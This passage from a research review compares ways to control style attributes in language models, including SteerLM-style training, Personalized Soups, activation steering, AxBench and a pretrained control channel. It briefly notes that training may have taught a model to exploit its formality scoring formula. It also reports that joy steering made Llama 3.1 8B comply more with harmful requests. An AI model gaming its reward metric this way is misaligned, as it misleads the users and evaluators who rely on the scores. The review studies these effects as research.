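The researchers also tested the trained model on requests that named both attributes, which it had not seen in training.

| Mean orthogonality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, such as harder and more formal | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions, such as harder but less formal | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Absolute difference | 0.114 | 0.005 |

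Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller difference as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the difference shrank mainly because performance on the easier requests worsened by 0.106, while performance on the harder requests improved by only 0.013. A user who wanted harder, less formal text would have gained very little by this measure.

The test had only two attributes and the user asked to change both, so a high score means that the model changed them in the wrong proportion. The result is relevant to independent control, but it doesn't show whether training prevented side effects on attributes that the user never mentioned.

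#### What the trained model wrote

In the first of two examples, the models were asked to make a news story about the singer Natalia Kills much more informal. The original model copied the story. The trained model wrote that she was "totally getting roasted on Twitter", and the formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4.

The reading grade also rose from 9.9 to 12.6, although the request didn't mention difficulty. The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words as the model added phrases such as "and she was all like". The longer sentences raised the grade by 3.9, while shorter words lowered it by 1.2. A reader might find the chatty version tiring, but probably not as hard as a text for the last year of high school.

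In the second example, the models were asked to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. The original model began, "The aforementioned incident transpired last night", and raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model wrote, "The events of last night occurred after midnight", and used shorter sentences throughout. Its version was clearly more formal, but the reading grade fell only to 5.8.

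The researchers picked this post because it showed the largest improvement in unnormalized side effects on two-attribute requests. Even on this post, the trained model mostly avoided making the text harder and barely made it easier.

### How well the formulas match people's judgment

To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare each source text with its rewrite on the four attributes. Its answers matched the formulas on 84% of comparisons for length, 73% for reading difficulty and formality, and 67% for lexical diversity. Random answers would match half the time, so the model and the formulas were measuring related things, though they often disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model, which makes it a weak standard for judging the formulas.

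People reviewed only the rewrites that the same model had flagged as unrelated to the source, plus a small random sample of the others. They did not rate how formal or difficult the texts were, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice or mind the side effects.

The training could also have taught the model to exploit the formulas. Adding adverbs and interjections lowers the formality score whether or not they suit the text, and the Natalia Kills example contains many of both. A person who compared the outputs from before and after training might judge that the one with the better score followed the request less well.

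In the main test, general models received requests in ordinary language. None had been trained with attribute labels or preference vectors, as in SteerLM and directional preference alignment, so the high orthogonality is not evidence that those methods fail. The reinforcement learning result comes from one 8B model with two attributes. Every task was a single rewrite, so the results don't show how well a model keeps other attributes steady when it answers a question from scratch or continues a conversation.

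### Related tests from 2026

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (January 2026), Labroo, Sheth and colleagues asked models for five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4, with and without a request for a second attribute. GPT-4.1 ranked the outputs by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers report that its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human participants.

The scores below are correlations between the requested order and the judged order, where 1 is perfect. In the "fixed" column, the second attribute had the same level in every output that GPT-4.1 compared. In the "random" column, its level varied.

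| Attribute, second attribute and task | Model | One attribute | Second one fixed | Second one random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor, with persuasiveness, in stories | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Humor, with persuasiveness, in stories | Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Clarity, with politeness, in stories | Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Formality, with assertiveness, in arguments | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
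| Formality, with assertiveness, in arguments | Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Llama's control of humor collapsed when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, but Qwen's hardly changed. Gemma kept its control of formality but lost most of its control of clarity. How much control is lost therefore depends on the model and the pair of attributes.

Most of the losses appeared even when the second attribute stayed fixed, so they may come partly from models following two instructions less well than one, whatever the attributes are. The ranking also doesn't measure the size of each change, so outputs in the right order could all be far too formal.

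Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied the more common case where a developer asks for a single style. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and found that about half of the 342 agents had only one style word in their prompts. They then tested 12 such words by having a language model compare each styled answer with a neutral one, so a score of 50% means the word made no difference.

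Asking for a concise answer lowered the expertise score to 25.6% and the helpfulness score to 23.2%. Short answers inevitably lose some detail, and the judge, Qwen3 8B, may also have favored longer ones. Other side effects are harder to attribute to length, and some were asymmetric, which a single correlation between two attributes can't represent. A request for impartiality made answers seem less empathetic (40.1%), while a request for empathy made them seem more impartial (57.6%).

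Naming the neglected attribute in the prompt had mixed results. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to be both concise and expert, its expertise score rose from 28% to 71%, but its conciseness score fell from 81% to 48%. In Qwen3 8B, asking for efficiency as well as politeness improved both, so a model can sometimes adopt a requested style without weakening another attribute.

Neither study replaces Chang and colleagues' test with ratings from real users. Cho and colleagues used no human judges, and they warn that short synthetic exchanges may exaggerate side effects. In *DimSteer* (2026), people used adjustable style controls to write and revise, but the paper presents its findings as evidence about interface design and user experience.

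The newest model in these two studies, GPT-5 mini, showed only weak effects in task-oriented conversations. Stronger models may be better at changing one attribute without changing others, or the style words may have changed GPT-5 mini's answers less.

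## Trained attribute controls compared with prompts, merged models and activation steering

A user who wants a short, casual answer can type "be brief and informal" into any chat model. Prompting needs no ratings or extra training, and a prompt can name attributes that no dataset covers, such as dry wit. It also tends to work better when a developer moves to a stronger model, whereas a team that uses SteerLM has to repeat its fine-tuning on attribute ratings. Some of the evidence supports the view that prompting makes trained attribute controls unnecessary. When Labroo and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 12B for five levels of formality, the order of the outputs matched the requests almost perfectly.

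A setting separate from the prompt can keep style steadier because a program can attach it to every turn, while the user's later messages can weaken an instruction given in the first message. A number may also allow finer control than words like "slightly" and "much", which models can interpret differently. Some developers also want a setting that the conversation can't easily override, such as a reading level that a school has chosen.

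How much a trained control gains from this depends on how the setting reaches the model. A developer can set SteerLM's attribute string in code, but the model still receives it as text alongside the conversation, and OpenAI's verbosity setting may work the same way. A developer could also repeat a plain instruction at every turn without training anything. Whether training makes a model follow requests better is therefore a separate question from whether the request should take some form other than a sentence.

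### Personalized Soups: eight combinations of preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, compared prompting with several kinds of training. They used three attributes, each with two opposite preferences:

| Attribute | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
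| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

Choosing one option from each row gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, such as simple, informative and friendly. All the methods started from Tulu-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. The prompting method only added the three preferences to the user's question.

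GPT-4 supplied the ratings for training. A larger Tulu model wrote responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which of two responses better met a single preference. Jang and colleagues used these judgments in three ways:

- For SFT, the model learned to produce the response GPT-4 had chosen, with the preference written into the input. This is close to attribute-conditioned SFT, although each training example had only one preference.
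- For the conditioned model, the input contained all three preferences. A reward model scored each response on all three, and PPO trained the model on the average. Scores of 0.9 for simplicity, 0.6 for informativeness and 0.3 for friendliness would give a reward of 0.6.
- For the merged models, PPO trained a separate specialist for each of the six preferences. To answer a request, a program averages the parameters of the three specialists it needs.

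The test had 50 prompts, each with all eight combinations. A judge compared two answers on each attribute, giving +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the sum decided the winner. The table shows how often each method beat prompting, leaving out ties.

| Method compared with prompting | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without any preferences in the prompt | 46.0% | 47.2% |
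| SFT | 51.9% | 57.7% |
| Conditioned model | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Merged models | 55.0% | 62.5% |

GPT-4 rated prompting and the first two trained methods almost equally, while people preferred all three trained methods to prompting. Each figure comes from at most 400 comparisons, so a lead of less than about five points could be chance. The judges also differed on the best method. GPT-4 chose the merged models over the conditioned model in 53.0% of comparisons, while people chose the conditioned model in 56.2%.

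The experiment favored training in one respect. Jang and colleagues chose each trained model's checkpoint by its average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the test, whereas prompting had no such selection step.

Tulu-7B also followed prompts poorly. Its responses with the three preferences added to the question beat its responses without them in only 54.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 52.8% of those judged by people. This left a lot of room for training to improve on prompting, so these 2023 results are weak evidence of how much a current chat model would gain.

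Adding the scores for the three attributes also hides side effects. An answer can win by being shorter and friendlier even if it has the wrong level of expertise.

The paper reports that when GPT-4 judged which answer was better in general, ignoring the preferences, the prompted model did much worse than the three trained methods. Those stayed about level with the original Tulu-7B, although they received the same requests. For this model at least, training reduced the loss in general quality that came with requesting a style.

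Merging also takes less training to extend. The researchers added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They retrained the conditioned model on all 16, but the merged system needed only two new specialists, and GPT-4 chose its responses in 59.1% of comparisons. Ten two-way attributes would give 1,024 combinations but require only 20 specialists. In principle, unequal weights in the average could also give intermediate styles, but the researchers only switched preferences on or off.

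### Steering through the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model while it writes. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. To find a direction for formality, a researcher can run the model on formal and informal texts, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract the informal average from the formal one. This gives a vector v. During generation, a program adds it to the hidden state h:

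new h = h + β · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by the vector's length leaves only its direction, so β alone sets the strength. A negative β makes the text less formal. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes up no space in the prompt, but it requires access to the hidden states, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. The vector can also pick up unwanted attributes, such as text length if the formal examples are longer than the informal ones.

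Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, tried a related method that changes the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. A single number sets the size of the change, and users can add several changes together. With neutral openings, the method raised the smallest GPT-2 model's share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 90.5%. The text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 29 to 54.

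#### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Each test pairs an ordinary instruction with an unrelated concept that the answer should include, such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". A language model gives the answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the benchmark combines them into one.

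On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting scored highest, at 0.894, though this was less than half the maximum. The fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and a vector made by subtracting averages scored 0.239. Stronger steering made the models worse at following the instruction.

AxBench's fine-tuning result doesn't carry over directly to SteerLM. AxBench provides 144 examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without, and the fine-tuning methods learn one concept at a time. This setup tests how well a model can learn a single behavior from a few examples. A SteerLM model trains on many thousands of labelled responses and learns to vary several attributes on request.

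*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later defended steering with sparse autoencoders, a type of activation steering that had also done badly. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often describe what a feature represents. The paper found that when a supervised procedure selected the features, steering with them performed almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But AxBench had ranked fine-tuning below prompting, so this doesn't overturn the sceptic's case.

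#### Emotion and personality

AxBench's concepts are mostly topics. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) steered models towards attributes closer to style, namely eight emotions, including anger, joy and pride, and five personality traits. GPT-4o identified the emotion in each open-ended answer and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

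| Method | Strength | Answers with the requested emotion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Medium | 74.6% | 4.9 |
| Instruction | High | 77.5% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 4.7 |
| Instruction with examples | High | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 |
| Vector at every layer | 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 |
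| Vector at every layer | 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| SFT | – | 73.5% | 4.8 |
| DPO | – | 57.8% | 4.5 |

An instruction with a few examples gave the best combination of emotion and fluency. The strongest vector produced the requested emotion more often but made the text much less fluent. The same general pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and the methods ranked in a similar order in human ratings.

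Prompting was weakest at controlling intensity. Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" changed the perceived tone but had little effect on how often the requested emotion appeared. Changing the strength of a steering vector had a smoother effect. The measure may explain part of this difference, because a mildly annoyed answer and a furious one can both count as angry. A user who wanted mild annoyance would need a test that rated how angry each answer was.

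When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a prompt with examples to elicit extraversion on a personality test, GPT-4o gave nearly every answer the maximum rating of 5. On that test and another based on writing style, applying a steering vector at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt.

The SFT models also had no control that a user could adjust. The researchers changed the intensity by varying the number of training steps, so each level needed its own model. The study did not include a model trained with the intensity as a label, which would have been a better test of SteerLM's approach.

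Steering toward emotions had side effects on safety. Joy made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to comply with harmful requests, whether it was induced with vectors or prompts. This effect seems to come at least partly from the emotion itself, so changing the steering method may not remove it. Anger vectors made the model's answers more toxic but made it slightly better at protecting private information.

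### A control channel learned in pretraining

Activation steering adds control to a finished model, whereas Castillo and colleagues build it in from the start of pretraining. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters, split between an encoder that reads a description of the text to come and a decoder that writes the text. Every layer of the decoder can read from the encoder, but the text cannot directly change what the encoder has read.

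The description uses 844 semantic features. They come from a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose 65,536 features the researchers filtered for quality and grouped by meaning. Each training example then takes four steps:

1. A program divides a web document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens.
2. Gemma and the autoencoder identify the features that are active in each segment.
3. The program lists some of the most active features as present and some inactive ones as absent. The number varies at random, so the model learns to use both short and long descriptions.
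4. The model learns to predict the segment from the description and the text before it.

In an ordinary document, much of what comes next can be predicted from the earlier text, so the features describing it add little. The researchers therefore cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled what followed. At these points the earlier text is a poor predictor, so the model has to rely on the features.

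Because the features come from another model, this method needs no human ratings, and a developer doesn't have to choose a few attributes before training. But labelling takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers reused the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a run of this length would have taken about half as much computing power as the pretraining.

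Mancelle-3B predicts the features of each segment before writing it, and a program mixes the user's target into that prediction at an adjustable strength. The target can come from AxBench's examples for the concept or from a one-sentence description, which a small trained network turns into feature values.

#### The steered conversations

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations, some of which had steered replies. To produce these replies, GPT-4.1 mini answered each of 137,001 instructions three times, each time with a different concept. It had to bring in the concept starting in the first sentence, without naming it or changing a factual answer. The researchers dropped 49,985 replies that contradicted an unsteered reply to the same instruction, leaving 361,018.

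The steered replies have a median length of 1,167 characters, compared with 338 for the unsteered ones. A model could therefore learn to write more whenever someone sets a concept, whatever the concept is. The evaluation would hardly show this side effect because it cut off every reply at 128 tokens.

#### Two baselines that put the request in the prompt

Castillo and colleagues also tested whether training on the steered conversations would give good control without the special pretraining. They started from Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and trained it on most of the ordinary SFT data used for Mancelle-3B. They then fine-tuned two copies on the 361,018 steered conversations, this time with the concept in the prompt. Both copies also trained on the unsteered replies, so they would still answer normally when nobody requested a concept.

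The first copy receives a written instruction that describes the concept, followed by the question. The second copy receives a SteerLM-style list of up to four of Mancelle's features, each with a level from 0 to 10. An illustrative entry is "circuit connections:8". The second copy trained on slightly fewer conversations, because 7,735 had no suitable feature.

The test used AxBench's scoring on 100 concepts, with ten instructions for each. GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and each score runs from 0 to 2. For methods with adjustable strength, the table shows results at the setting with the highest concept score.

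| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt only | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, activation steering by subtracted averages | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B, separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on written instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on SteerLM-style lists | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
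| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, target from one sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3 3B, prompt only | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Training made Pythia much better at following a written instruction. Its concept score was 0.28 without any steering and 0.45 with the instruction alone. After training on the steered conversations, it scored 1.61 with the same instruction. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, which are stronger models with far more training, scored well below 1.61, though their answers were more fluent.

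These two models scored about 1.2 from a prompt alone, so the gain from special training depends heavily on how well a model already follows instructions. This also supports part of the sceptic's case. Neither model was trained on the steered conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much that training would have helped.

#### Sentences, lists and the separate channel

The written instructions steered responses much more strongly than the SteerLM-style lists, with almost the same fluency. But the numbers in these lists differ in meaning from real SteerLM labels. In SteerLM, "humor:8" rates the response. In these lists, the number reflects how closely a feature's description matches the concept's, so it doesn't measure how strongly the reply expresses either.

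The labels were also less accurate in the test than in training. During training, the program kept only features that were clearly more active in the steered reply than in an unsteered one. In the test there was no reply to check, so it used the four features with the closest descriptions. Before any learned correction, the similarity between the features chosen this way and those calculated from examples was only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap between 1.61 and 1.13 may therefore come more from the quality of the labels than from their format.

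The lists did about as well as the separate channel when both relied on the same kind of matching. In that comparison, Mancelle-3B scored 1.10 for the concept and 0.83 for fluency, while Pythia with the lists scored 1.13 and 1.06. The base models differ, which could also affect the scores, but ordinary SFT on an attribute string gave as much control as a channel learned throughout pretraining.

Castillo and colleagues caution that their comparison favors the copy trained on written instructions, because it received requests in the same form during training and testing. Mancelle-3B was trained on features taken from the text itself but tested with targets calculated in another way. This difference matters for judging the architecture, but it matters less for users, since most would write a sentence anyway.

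The separate channel did hold up better than prompt-based control when text in the conversation told the model to leave out the concept.

The researchers also trained a smaller, 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of almost the same size on the same data. The version with the separate channel gave stronger or more fluent steering than the usual methods did on the ordinary model. But Pythia is the only model for which the paper describes the two copies trained with requests in the prompt, so this closely matched comparison leaves out the method that did best at the larger size.

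#### What happened at lower strengths

The strength of the channel is adjustable, so it might seem suited to intermediate requests. These are Mancelle-3B's results with targets from examples, where quality combines instruction-following and fluency:

| Strength | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

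Less than a tenth of the total increase in concept score occurs by strength 3, halfway up the scale. Quality falls only slightly, whereas the activation-steering result in the previous table was barely coherent text. The researchers did not test strengths above 6, so the concept score might have kept rising. A developer could relabel the scale to spread the effect more evenly.

The judge gives 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if the reply mentions it and 2 if the reply clearly incorporates it. An average of 1.00 at strength 5 could therefore come from half the replies scoring 0 and half scoring 2, with no reply expressing the concept moderately.

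The judge's scores are also only approximate. Three people rated 150 replies, and their ratings matched the judge's exactly on 60.0% of concept scores and 42.0% of fluency scores. Most of the disagreement about fluency came from 73 replies that people rated 2 and the judge rated 1. Where the judge gave these small models fluency scores near 1, people would probably rate the text higher.

Mancelle-3B is weak by current standards. It answered 35.0% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, while Qwen2.5 3B answered 57.0% correctly. A channel that works in Mancelle-3B might work better or worse in a model that can already follow a detailed request.

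### Testing trained controls against a current model

The largest model in any of these comparisons was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and most had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Prompting alone would probably work much better on a current frontier model. Chang and colleagues found that better prompts did little to reduce side effects, so training might still help with those.

The results also don't show whether a number such as "verbosity:2" gives finer control than a phrase such as "medium length", because Personalized Soups used opposite extremes and the SteerLM-style baseline had one fixed set of levels for each concept. Only Personalized Soups combined several style attributes, and it added their scores together. The topics in AxBench are a poor substitute for style attributes, because an answer can mention circuits briefly without changing its overall tone.

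A more direct test could use one current model and one set of responses rated for verbosity, formality and humor. One copy of the model would train on the responses with their ratings as numbers, and another with the same ratings in words, such as "fairly short, quite formal and slightly funny". A third copy would get no extra training, just a prompt describing the style in words. People would rate each copy's answers on all three attributes for every combination of levels, both in the first answer and after a long conversation.
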